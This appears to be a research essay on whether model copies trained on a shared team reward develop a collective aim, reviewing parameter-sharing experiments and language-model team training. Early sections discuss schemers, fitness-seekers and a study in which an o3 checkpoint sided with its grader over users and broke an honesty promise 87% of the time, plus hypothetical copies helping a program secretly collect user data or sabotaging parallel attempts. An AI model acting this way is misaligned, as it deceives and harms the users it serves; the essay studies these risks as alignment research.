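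The same paper gives a reason to expect more than habits if training is varied. In its simplified model, training has a total effort P to spend. It can spend f(x) of this on an ability to search for good actions while the model runs, where x is the strength of the search, and use the rest to tune habits. The search helps in every environment, but the tuning has to be divided among N environments that each need different behaviour. Each environment then benefits from

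(P − f(x))/N + x

and training picks the x that makes this largest. As an illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 environments, the best x is 5, and tuned habits contribute 997.5 to each environment. With 147 environments, the number in Avalon-M1's training, the best x is 73.5, and habits contribute only about 31.

Hubinger and colleagues call the model's assumptions questionable, and one of them fits poorly here, since software projects and data analyses don't need completely different behaviour. Even if we accept the model, it gives a reason for the network to search but doesn't determine what the network searches for. A complex environment also contains more possible proxies and makes each more useful as a shortcut, so the variety that favours an optimizer may also favour an objective other than the team's outcome.

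### Five motivations with the same team reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation that would do about equally well in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or want training to keep selecting them. Schemers want this too, but only as a means to a long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour, and a model driven by roles and habits would be one example.

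The essay defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, even if they come from different transcripts. A model that seeks reward on the episode would therefore cooperate with all the copies that share its score, with no interest in what they are making. An even more selfish model might care only about the reinforcement of its current action. But if every action receives the same final team score, what is best for that action is also best for the team, so this model would cooperate equally well.

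Suppose a copy is the tester on a team building software for a user. It finds a bug in the programmer's code and writes a careful report. The programmer fixes the bug, and the team's score goes up. At least five motivations would lead to that report, and three changes to the situation help distinguish them. Another company's model could replace the programmer. The program could meet its targets by secretly collecting the user's private data, so the team's success would harm the user. Or the tester could be alone with the broken program.

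| What moves the copy | The teammate is a stranger | The team's success would harm the user | The copy works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's outcome | Reports the bug if that helps the joint result | Helps to finish the program anyway | Fixes the bug itself |
| Reward in the episode | Reports it if the stranger's work could affect its own score | Goes along unless it expects the grader to penalize the harm | Does whatever it expects the grader to reward |
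| The prompt's instruction to cooperate | Reports it if the instruction covers the stranger | Goes along unless another instruction forbids it | Has nobody to cooperate with and follows the rest of the prompt |
| Being helpful to whoever sends a message | Helps with whatever the stranger asks | Helps the teammate who asks, unless the user objects | Does what the user last asked for |
| Performing its assigned role well | Tests the stranger's code as before | Reports the data collection if a good tester would | Reports the bug and leaves it unfixed |

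These are predictions for pure cases, and an actual model is probably a mixture. We learn the least from replacing the programmer, because all five copies would normally still report the bug. If the stranger's work stops counting towards the joint result, the helpful copy still answers the stranger's questions, but the copy that cares about the team's outcome has no reason to. Having a copy work alone better separates caring about the outcome from caring about the role, because a tester that only wants to be a good tester is finished once it has written the report.

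In the harm column, a copy that cares only about the team's outcome treats the user badly, since a collective aim need not include people outside the team. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, raises this concern about training agents in environments that reward cooperation. The agents might cooperate with each other but not much with people, just as people might not cooperate much with very different aliens. He adds that agents rewarded for following human instructions might do so only because they expect it to bring them more resources. That would be a sixth motivation, and as long as following instructions brought them resources, it would look exactly like the motivation in the third row of the table.

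A copy's loyalty to its team might not extend to other teams of the same copies. Group-relative training compares several attempts at the same problem, so an attempt that lowered the others' scores would get a higher advantage. Redwood Research's list of possible fitness-seekers includes a model that aims to beat parallel attempts. Training would reinforce such sabotage only if one attempt could affect another, which developers can prevent by running the attempts in isolation.

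### What training seems to select for

Experiments have begun to test for one of these motivations, though so far in single agents and not in teams. A model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what the user wants, as long as the grader and the user agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore make the model believe that the grader and the user disagree.

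The researchers generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and train the model further on them. One version of the model gets documents describing a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second version gets documents with the preferences swapped. Both versions then do the same coding tasks. If comprehensions are more common in the version trained on documents where the grader prefers them, the model follows the grader's preference over the users', and the difference between the two rates shows how strongly.

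The preferences have to be opposed because a model that serves users, when told that the grader likes comprehensions, might infer that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw such inferences in early trials. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please a grader, users and the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

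They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate states) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while comparisons that left out the grader changed little. In another test, the model had promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

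This is a problem for the view that reinforcement learning only builds fixed habits, because a habit of finishing tasks no matter what would not depend so much on what the model has read about its grader. The result doesn't help the case for a collective optimizer either, because the late checkpoint followed the grader's supposed preference against the wishes of the people it was working for. If a team-trained model developed in the same way, it would belong in the second row of the table. Whether it would is very uncertain, since these checkpoints come from one run, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and no copy had a teammate.

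### One network, many behaviours

A model's motivation may also vary with its input. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. The same model might try to satisfy the user in an ordinary chat and think about graders in a coding task that resembles its training.

The policy depends on the context, so prompts that begin "you are the tester" and "you are the chief executive" can produce behaviours with little in common. The network can store both, just as it stores how to write a legal letter and how to write a recipe. A single team score reinforces each behaviour in the context where it occurred. After training, the executive copy might focus on budgets and the tester copy on bugs, with no copy reasoning about the team's outcome in any context.

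Different histories are enough to lead copies into different roles, even without role labels. Four copies might share the same prompt and the habit of taking a part of the job that nobody has claimed. One copy posts on the message board that it will build the database. The next copy reads this and takes the website, and the other two take what is left. Each copy has only read the board and applied the same habit, though from outside the result looks like a plan for dividing the work.

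Contexts are never completely separate, because an update made for the tester changes weights that the executive also uses. Training might therefore favour something the roles share. Redwood Research suggests that a widely applicable thought pattern gets reinforced in more situations than a narrow one, which would favour a single goal over a kludge. But "do the job in the prompt well" also applies in every role, and a language model has much less to learn before it can follow that rule.

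### Goals of the members or goals of the group

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) considers large groups of generally intelligent AI systems working together, many of which may have started as copies. He distinguishes these groups from a single system whose modules are trained together on one objective. In a collective, the optimization applies to each member's policy, and members cooperate because it suits their own incentives.

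Copies that share weights and a team reward fit each description only partly. Each copy is a general agent that could take on any role, like a member of one of Ngo's collectives, but the copies are trained centrally on one objective, as modules are. Several claims in his essay therefore apply only in part, and we can't determine from it whether such training gives goals to the members or to the group.

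Ngo's main claim about goals is that a collective will probably be less goal-directed than a single system of equal intelligence, because its members may want different things. This places goals in the members and supports the view that a group can do useful work without a collective aim. The claim is less convincing for copies that share one set of weights and one score, although their roles could still give them different goals. Ngo also allows that competition among members can make a group more goal-directed than they are, as competition between companies does for humanity. That case does not support a collective optimizer either, because no member chose the group's direction, and a collective optimizer requires the copies themselves to act for the outcome.

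Ngo also observes that a group reasons partly through its norms. For example, a well-structured debate helps sort good claims from bad ones, whatever the debaters want. If so, part of a team's competence would lie in how it passes work around, which fits the view that copies learn roles and habits. The claim in Ngo's essay most favourable to the collective view is that a system of modules trained end to end on one objective is a single AI. Someone who thinks of copies as modules could say the same of the team.

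In a comment on Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson doubts that there is a sharp boundary between one AI and several. He lists degrees of relatedness, from bitwise identical systems to systems with different architectures. One of these, the same network with no common memory, describes copies in separate contexts. He also offers two tests for when there are several AIs. The first is whether the systems have different final goals and have to deal with each other strategically, for example by acting randomly so the other can't predict them. The second is whether two groups of computers would both go on optimizing if someone cut every cable between them.

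The two tests give different results for a collective optimizer. Its copies count as one AI by the first test because they share a goal. They count as two by the second because, if the cables were cut, each half would keep working for the outcome as well as it could. Whether the copies are one agent is therefore a separate question from whether they have a collective aim.

### When a habit turns into an aim

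Supporters of the collective view can accept most of this for present models but argue that habits will turn into aims as models become more capable, because fixed habits score worse when training is varied. The o3 results give this argument some support, since later checkpoints adjusted their behaviour to their beliefs about the grader far more than earlier ones did. The results also show that an aim learned in training may be directed at the grader.

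A test for a collective aim has to change what a copy believes about the effect of its habit without changing its role or instructions. Suppose copies acting as testers always sent bug reports to a lead during training. One version of the model could then learn from documents that leads act on these reports, and another version could learn that leads throw them away and only direct fixes reach the product. A copy acting from habit would send the report in both versions, while a copy that cares about the outcome would send it in the first and fix the bug itself in the second.

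A reward-seeker could also pass this test, by assuming that the grader rewards a working product. To rule that out, the documents would also have to describe a grader that scores testers by the number of reports they send. A copy that still fixed the bug would be acting for the product, against its habit and its expected reward. If this became more common at later checkpoints of a team-training run, it would be good evidence that habits were turning into a collective aim. If team scores rose while the copies kept sending reports they believed nobody would read, the roles-and-habits view would explain the model better. Reward-seeking would remain possible until a further test removed the grader's preference for reports.

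## The case that sharing weights is a training economy, and the game experiments behind it

Most researchers who train a team of agents on one set of weights do so because a single network takes less memory than one per agent and learns from every agent's experience. They have no theory about what the agents will pursue. On this view, sharing weights is a practical choice, like batch size, and is little evidence of the agents' goals. Game experiments mostly support this view, but they also show that sharing affects which solutions training finds.

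### Pooled experience and labels

Researchers call the technique parameter sharing, and it is older than deep learning. Terry and colleagues trace it to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan that compared independent and cooperative agents. In 2017, Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer applied it to cooperative agents with deep networks, and Chu and Ye did so at about the same time. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2023) credits Gupta and co-authors with finding that agents can learn better overall when they learn from each other's experience.

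The justification has hardly changed since. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) uses one network for five agents because earlier work had found that a shared network learns effective teamwork with much less computation than a separate network for each agent.

A simple way to pool the agents' experience is to put it in a common store. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every agent adds its steps to a store of up to 100,000 records. Each record holds an agent's observation, its action, the reward it got and its next observation. Training draws 64 records at a time, regardless of which agents they came from, and uses them to adjust the shared network. If ten agents each act for 400 steps, the shared network gets 4,000 examples, whereas ten separate networks would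 get 400 each.

The amount of data that training needs also depends on the size of the set of policies it has to search. According to *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), sharing weights can only shrink this set. In the paper's analysis, sharing changes the amount of data needed by a constant factor and doesn't affect whether dividing a task among several agents is worthwhile.

If the agents need to behave differently, the network needs a label identifying the agent whose observation it is processing. The label is usually a list of zeros with a single 1 at the agent's position, so the second of four agents gets 0, 1, 0, 0. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes shared weights with such a label as a common technique for cooperative tasks. Terry and colleagues proved that a labelled policy can represent any collection of separate policies, but several experiments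 below show that training often fails to find the right one.

Terry and colleagues also point out that in a competitive game, sharing weights with labels amounts to simple self-play, where a program improves by playing against itself. Their tests included the video game Pong, in which the same weights controlled two opposing paddles, so sharing weights is not enough to give agents a common aim.

### What pooling does to a team score

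Pooling can also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's actions earned a shared score. Suppose ten agents each choose at random between a useful action, which adds 1 to the team score, and a useless one. The average score is 5, which we use as the baseline. Each agent's update is the score minus 5, multiplied by +2 if it chose the useful action and −2 if it didn't.

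This update averages +1, so it favours the useful action, but its standard deviation is 3 because the other nine agents' choices also change the score. A separate network has to average out this noise using only its own agent's data. With shared weights, training can average the ten agents' updates, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.34. A separate network would need five times as many episodes to estimate the direction equally well.

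For n agents, the variance of the update is n − 1 with separate weights and 2(n − 1)/n with shared weights, so sharing reduces the data needed by a factor of n/2. The reduction is smaller than a factor of n because all the agents multiply their updates by the same score, which makes their errors correlated. With two agents, both updates contain the same error, so sharing doesn't reduce the data needed.

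The average update is +1 in either case. In this example, sharing weights improves the estimate of the direction in which the team reward pushes each agent, but doesn't change that direction. This is the simplest form of the economy view, and it assumes that the same action is useful for every agent.

### Battles in StarCraft

The StarCraft multi-agent challenge is a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit, the opponents follow fixed rules, and all agents receive the same reward. Yu and colleagues compared teams whose agents shared networks with teams in which each agent had its own. For each of six random seeds, they took the median win rate over the last ten evaluations, each of 32 test battles. The table gives the median over the seeds.

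| Map | Shared networks | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100% | 99.1% |
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 99.1% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100% | 93.8% |
| 3s5z | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| corridor | 100% | 82.2% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1% | 44.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4% | 37.8% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3% | 11.4% |
| MMM2 | 90.6% | 13.0% |

On the easy maps, separate networks already win nearly every battle, so sharing weights can add almost nothing. Sharing helps most on MMM2, where the team has seven marines, two marauders and one medivac, a unit that heals the others. The seven marines can learn a great deal from each other. The medivac's job is very different from a marine's, but the agents' observations contain their labels, so a single network can treat them differently.

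These results are good evidence that sharing helps in this type of game, but they don't isolate the reason. The teams with separate networks also had separate value networks, which predict the return and provide the baseline, so part of the gap could come from worse baselines. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z the shared teams' win rate had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across seeds, so the size of that gap is quite uncertain. The table also doesn't show whether separate networks would catch up with ten times as much data, as they should if sharing is purely a training economy.

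### Twenty-five cooperative tasks

StarCraft and the training algorithm might both be unusual. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks with five seeds each. They trained every algorithm with and without shared weights, and added labels when the agents shared. All agents in a task received the same reward. The tasks included StarCraft battles, simple navigation, collecting food on a grid, moving shelves in a warehouse, and six variants of small matrix games, where two agents repeatedly choose from a table of payoffs.

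Averaged over the algorithms, sharing weights raised returns in every group of tasks except the matrix games, but the researchers say the differences between these averages do not seem statistically significant. They find stronger evidence in individual combinations of algorithm and task, including a navigation task in which one agent has to tell another where to go.

In the food and warehouse tasks, sharing weights tended to help more where rewards were rarer. A warehouse team gets a reward only when a robot delivers a requested shelf, which takes a long series of correct moves. If one of four robots with separate networks does this by luck, only its network learns from the delivery, while training reinforces whatever the other three robots happened to be doing. When the robots share weights, all four learn from the delivery, although the update still contains the noise from the other three.

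In one of the matrix games, the team gets 10 if one agent picks the first action and the other picks the third, and 2 if both pick the second. If both pick the first or both pick the third, the team gets a penalty k, and every other combination gives nothing. With k = −25, all nine algorithms with shared weights averaged about 2 per round, although 10 was available. Against a partner that picks at random, the first action is worth −5 on average and the second about 0.67, so early training pushes both agents towards the second. More data only makes that push more accurate, so it is not surprising that sharing weights didn't help here.

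### Grouping agents before they share

If sharing weights helps similar agents and hinders different ones, it makes sense to share them only among similar agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots running a restaurant. The cooks don't need to learn separately how to chop ingredients, but they have almost nothing to learn from the waiters.

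Their method sorts the agents before reinforcement learning starts. The agents act for a while, and one network turns each agent's number into a short code. A second network uses this code, along with the agent's observation and action, to predict the reward and the next observation. Agents whose actions have similar consequences get similar codes. A standard clustering algorithm groups these codes, and each group of agents gets its own network.

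In a coloured warehouse task, robots could deliver only shelves of their own colour, and each robot was rewarded only for its own deliveries. With eight robots, the teams' best total return was 0.28 with separate networks, 10.35 with one labelled network and 20.88 with one network per group. With sixteen robots, the figures were 0.33, 21.30 and 32.27. The single labelled network's results varied widely between seeds.

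This task provides the best evidence here for the economy view, because sharing helped greatly even though no robot received a team reward. Christianos and colleagues explain that sharing combined the rare rewards of all the robots and so gave training a useful direction.

The result was different when agents had to move to landmarks of their own colour without being able to see that colour. Separate networks learned this task easily because rewards were frequent. With 30 agents and five colours in unequal groups, separate networks scored −388 and grouped networks −379 (higher is better). A single network with labels scored −722, and a single network without them scored −1,339.

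The labelled network had all the information it needed. To test whether it failed because it was too small, Christianos and colleagues increased its parameters in proportion to the number of colours, but it still failed. They conclude that the agents interfered with each other's learning, because an update that helped one agent undid what another had learned.

Their agents shared a reward in only one task, MMM2. The return was 72 with separate networks, 129 with a single unlabelled network, 168 with labels and 179 with groups. They were surprised that even the unlabelled network did better than separate ones. They suggest that the units need to act alike, for instance by attacking the same enemy, and that sharing weights plays an underrated role in decomposing a shared reward.

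The calculation with ten agents shows how the second explanation could work. But the evidence for it is weak, because only one task had a shared reward and the researchers didn't test the two explanations separately. Training a robot team once on its total deliveries and once on individual deliveries would be a better test. If sharing weights helps to decompose a joint reward, it should help more when the team is trained on the total.

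Agents can pool experience without sharing weights. In SEAC, an earlier method by Christianos and colleagues, each agent keeps its own network but also learns from the others' experience. They describe its performance as state of the art, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the pooled data. But SEAC doesn't save memory. With 200 agents, they couldn't run separate networks at all, while their newer method needed only four networks.

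Their grouping method separates agents by the consequences of their actions, so it can't separate agents that have the same abilities and rewards but should take on different roles. Copies of a language model working for a team reward are often in this position.

### When the agents must do different things

The two taxis that need to go to different places show the simplest way that sharing weights can fail. Without labels, each picks the first of two actions with the same probability p, so they pick different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

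Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to any even number n of agents. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. The team gets 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. If every agent chooses 0 with probability θ, each of the two winning combinations has probability θ^(n/2) × (1 − θ)^(n/2), so the expected reward is

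J(θ) = 2 × θ^(n/2) × (1 − θ)^(n/2)

The expected reward is largest at θ = 1/2, where θ(1 − θ) is largest. Separate policies can earn 1, while the best expected reward for a shared policy is 2/2ⁿ, which is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten.

The proof is correct, but the exponential gap depends on the game rewarding only two exact combinations. If any even split counted as a success, ten agents tossing coins would succeed about 25% of the time (252 of 1,024 combinations), and a hundred agents would still succeed about 8% of the time. The original game is so hard because particular agents have to match each other, and a policy without labels can't distinguish those agents from the rest. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* cites the exponential loss as a general drawback of parameter sharing, but it applies only to games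 of this type.

Labels remove the limit. The rule "choose 0 if your number is in the first half, otherwise choose 1" earns 1 every time, and a single network can represent it. In the matrix game of Papoudakis and colleagues, with the penalty k set to zero, a shared policy that has no labels and treats every round alike can average at most 5 per round. All nine algorithms they trained shared weights and used labels, and they averaged practically 10, so one network had learned to make its two agents choose differently.

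Different contexts can serve as labels, but only if the agents can use the difference to coordinate. Suppose each taxi privately sees a random number from 1 to 100. A rule such as "go to the station if your number is above 50" is equivalent to tossing a coin, and the taxis still fail half the time. If they send each other their numbers, the one with the higher number can take the station. They then toss coins only when the numbers are equal, and fail 0.5% of the time. Copies of a language model that read each other's messages can break the tie the same way, even if their prompts are identical.

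Separate policies have their own coordination problems. Kuba and colleagues describe two agents that each choose a number and receive the product of the two as their reward. The first agent's choices average −0.25 and the second's 0.25. The first would do better by raising its average, because its partner's number is usually positive, and the second would do better by lowering its own. If both move by 1, their averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from about −0.06 to −0.56. Agents with a single shared average couldn't fail this way, since they would always move in the same direction.

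### Labels that training fails to use

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman et al., 2024) tested both problems in two simple games. One rewards agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. Each episode lasts ten steps, and the agents can see everyone's earlier actions. The table gives the average reward over ten seeds after training with REINFORCE.

| Agents | Different actions: separate | Different actions: shared | Different actions: shared with labels | Same action: separate | Same action: shared | Same action: shared with labels |
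|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

When the actions have to differ, labels help the shared policy, but it still does much worse than separate policies. When the actions have to match, an unlabelled shared policy coordinates perfectly, while sixteen separate policies hardly ever coordinate. Labels make the shared policy worse here because they let the agents' actions diverge. With the amount of training held fixed, sharing made agreement easy and specialization hard, so it affected much more than training speed.

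Tessera and colleagues then asked why labels help so little. Two agents that see almost the same thing but need to act differently push the shared weights in opposite directions. The researchers compared the directions of the agents' updates and found that they often conflicted. When they removed the observations and gave the network only the label, the conflict almost disappeared and scores rose, but most real tasks require observations.

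Their solution is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It receives an agent's label and produces that agent's policy weights, and the policy then receives only the observation. In symbols, agent i's weights are

θᵢ = h(eᵢ; ψ)

where eᵢ encodes the label and ψ is the one set of parameters that training adjusts. Each agent's updates are first averaged over its own experience and only then passed back to ψ, so noise in the observations mixes less with the differences between agents. When Tessera and colleagues put the observations back into the hypernetwork, performance dropped in both environments where they tried it.

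Across 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, the method generally did about as well as the better of the alternatives. In a task where four agents have to spread out, it matched separate networks, while ordinary sharing struggled. In StarCraft-like battles, where ordinary sharing was already the standard choice, the method reached similar final performance. Ordinary sharing was also competitive in navigation tasks with frequent rewards and only two or four agents, even when each agent had a different goal.

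With this method, engineers no longer have to give up efficient training to get agents that can specialize. It also makes sharing a matter of degree. In the simplest version, the hypernetwork has a separate row of numbers for each agent and one row that all agents use. Without the common row, training would be the same as training separate networks. The agents are no longer strictly copies, because their policies use different weights, even though one set of parameters generates all of those weights.

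*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses full sharing as one of four baselines in six environments, alongside HyperMARL and two other methods that let agents differ. One of those, CASH, generates new weights for every agent at every step. It performed erratically, and some runs never reached a competitive reward. Still, sharing is not always the better choice, even when agents have a common goal. *CocoRNA* (2026) tests it outside games, with several agents that work together to design an RNA molecule. Over six seeds, agents with a common policy did slightly worse than agents with separate policies, possibly because each part of the molecule needs a different strategy.

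### What a better score can show

In the StarCraft comparison and the 25-task benchmark, teams were trained on the same team reward whether or not their agents shared weights. On MMM2, the team with shared weights had a win rate of 90.6%, compared with 13.0% for the team without them. The gap shows that the first team learned to fight much better, but it is not good evidence that the second cared less about winning, since a fully devoted but unskilled team would also lose most of its battles.

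A low score is also poor evidence against a collective aim, because two identical collective optimizers with no labels and no way to communicate would still fail half the time when they had to choose different actions. In the game that rewards matching, a simple habit is enough for a perfect score, even without a collective aim.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could first train the separate networks for longer, until both teams won equally often. They could then change the game so that the usual tactics no longer helped the team, for example by making healed units lose health. If the team with shared weights changed its tactics more readily, that would be some evidence that sharing affects what agents pursue, provided both teams could observe the change and had learned to predict its effects. None of the comparisons above included such a test.

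The economy view is therefore right that higher returns under sharing are not evidence of a collective aim. But the experiments don't support the stronger claim that sharing has no effect on aims. Sharing can have effects other than the ones engineers use it for. For example, we have already seen that it makes it much easier for agents to settle on a common convention, which few people would describe as saving data.

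The games may also be a poor guide to language models. The networks in the coloured-landmark experiment had about 18,000 parameters, started from random weights and learned a single task. This training put little pressure on them to represent the team's outcome separately from the moves that usually led to it. Unlike a language model, they also had no earlier knowledge of teams for training to build on.

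## One policy or one per role in language-model teams

A language model can solve problems, check answers and follow a role description before team training starts, so pooling the roles' experience may help it less than it helped the networks in the game experiments. Several groups have now trained language-model teams with a single policy for all roles and with a separate policy for each. If both kinds of team get the same reward, any difference in what they learn should come from whether the roles share weights.

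The most detailed comparison is in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, by Zeng, Wu and colleagues.

### Three workflows, each trained both ways

Zeng and colleagues used three kinds of team. In the revision loop, a generator writes an answer, and an evaluator either accepts it or sends it back with a critique. On mathematics problems the generator gets up to three turns. In the voting workflow, three voters answer independently, and an aggregator picks one of their answers or combines them. In the orchestrator workflow, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

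They trained these teams on mathematics and programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Every role received a reward of 1 if the team's final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Either all roles shared one adapter, or each type of role had its own. They trained each of the 36 combinations once. When each type of role has its own adapter, the aggregator's is separate, but the three voters still share one, so they are still copies trained on a team reward.

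For comparison, the researchers also trained a single agent on the same problems and put the resulting model into every role of each workflow. This separates the benefit of a better model from the benefit of learning to work in a team. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at each run's best checkpoint in the first 300 training steps.

| Model and workflow | Math: shared | Math: separate | Math: single-agent model in every role | Code: shared | Code: separate | Code: single-agent model in every role |
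|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, revision loop | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| 0.6B, voting | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.6B, orchestrator | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| 1.7B, revision loop | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 | 16.2 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| 1.7B, voting | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| 1.7B, orchestrator | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 21.7 |
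| 4B, revision loop | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 | 38.1 | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| 4B, voting | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 29.7 | 32.2 | 35.8 |
| 4B, orchestrator | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 | 31.3 | 33.6 | 40.0 |

The single-agent models, from smallest to largest, solved 31.4%, 49.9% and 66.6% of the mathematics problems and 11.8%, 19.4% and 33.3% of the programming problems when answering alone.

The researchers treat differences below about two points as ties. By that standard, separate adapters did better in 13 of the 18 pairs, the shared adapter in one, and four were ties. The shared adapter did better in the 4B revision loop on code, where the run with separate adapters ended early. When the researchers compared the two runs at about the same training step, the gap shrank from 7.8 points to 1.8, which is within the noise.

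Joint training improved every team over its untrained version, but only the revision loop with separate adapters clearly beat a model trained alone. It did so on mathematics at all three model sizes and on code at the two smaller ones. In the voting and orchestrator workflows, the model trained alone did about as well as the trained team or better.

The roles that decide the final answer learned much the same rules under both arrangements. When the 1.7B voters split two to one on a mathematics problem, the untrained aggregator sided with the majority 73% of the time. Training raised this to 89%, whether or not the aggregator shared its weights with the voters. It also made the aggregator less likely to pick a lone voter who was right. Following the majority is a good rule for an aggregator that can't tell which answer is correct, so a simple habit or a concern for the team's result could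 explain this behaviour equally well.

A voting team could also benefit if its voters tried different approaches. On mathematics, however, the three voters had a mix of right and wrong answers to a problem only 1.04 times as often as independent solvers would. They had the same instructions and couldn't see each other's work, so they had little to coordinate on.

### Short outputs get most of the shared gradient

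The shared teams mostly learned more slowly, because training averaged the loss over the tokens of each output, so a short output counted as much as a long one. In the 1.7B voting run on mathematics, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241, so an aggregator token had about 14 times the weight of a voter token.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the shared weights. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of the same size in an unrelated direction. The average of L such gradients has a length proportional to 1/√L, so the gradient from an aggregator's output is about 3.7 times as long as the gradient from a voter's. The sum of three voters' gradients, also in unrelated directions, is √3 times as long as one voter's gradient. If we add the lengths of the two roles' gradients, the aggregator would account for about 68% of the total, although it writes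 only one of the four outputs.

Zeng and colleagues measured an even higher share in this run, between 76% and 90%. In the 4B voting run, it was at least 91%. On code, where the 1.7B aggregator and voters wrote outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was between 15% and 33%, close to the 25% it would have if every output contributed equally.

The update also departs in this way from the plain gradient of the team's expected score, which would weight every token equally. In the run with separate adapters, the aggregator's gradient was just as dominant but couldn't change the voters' weights. The optimizer also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so an adapter with small gradients can still learn at a normal speed.

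To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the shared 1.7B voting team, multiplying each output's loss by the average length of its role's outputs. They compared runs in pairs, counting the training steps each run took to reach 90% of the improvement that both achieved. The original shared run needed 281 steps and the reweighted run needed 136. The run with separate adapters needed 109, but to reach a slightly different target. The reweighted team's best score was 49.2%, within noise of the 50.9% for separate adapters.

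So most of the delay in this workflow came from how the loss weighted the roles, which an engineer can change without giving each role its own policy. Reweighting closed 56% of the early accuracy gap between the shared voters and the separate ones. Interference between roles, which Christianos and colleagues found in their coloured-landmark games, could explain the rest, but this experiment doesn't test for it.

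### Copies in parallel and the drift of their adapter

Separate adapters also have a problem, because they get unequal numbers of weight updates. At each training step, the team attempts 64 problems eight times each, and the optimizer updates an adapter's weights once for every 512 outputs. The aggregator writes 512 outputs, so its adapter gets one update. The three voters write 1,536 outputs between them, so their shared adapter gets three.

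With separate adapters, the 1.7B voting team's mathematics score peaked at 50.9% at step 190 and fell to 40.7% by step 300. The 4B team's score fell from 68.1% at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215. The damage was in the voters. By step 290, the entropy of the 1.7B voters' outputs (how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens) was 12 times its value at step 20, while the aggregator's entropy had fallen slightly.

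Zeng and colleagues then combined the voters' three adjustments into one, using the same number of outputs. The team learned about as fast, passed its earlier peak and reached 60.9% at step 470, with no clear decline by step 500. They conclude only that combining the adjustments delays the decline, because a longer run might still show one.

Accuracy also fell in two other runs, one in which each voter was rewarded only for its own answer and one in which the model trained on the voters' task without an aggregator. A breakdown in cooperation is therefore unlikely to explain this decline.

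The shared adapter took four adjustments per training step and stayed close to its peak. But the reweighted shared adapter, which gave the voters more influence, fell from 49.2% to 34.7%. The ordinary shared adapter seems to have avoided this decline because the voters' outputs had little effect on it.

Which arrangement is better therefore depends on when training stops. The 1.7B voting team with separate adapters is 4.4 points ahead when both arrangements are compared at their best checkpoints, but 5.8 points behind at step 300. These gaps are weak evidence about whether sharing weights makes a model more cooperative, because both depend heavily on how the training code forms batches.

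### How the generator and evaluator learned to retry

The revision loop is the only workflow where joint training produced something that training alone did not. The generator could write at most 5,120 tokens per turn on mathematics problems. In the untrained 4B team, 4% of the generator's first attempts reached this limit. After 220 training steps with separate adapters, 60% did, and 98% of the finished first attempts were correct. The evaluator had learned to send the unfinished attempts back, and the generator completed many of them on a later turn. The team later solved 503 of the 838 problems that had an unfinished first attempt and no correct answer yet.

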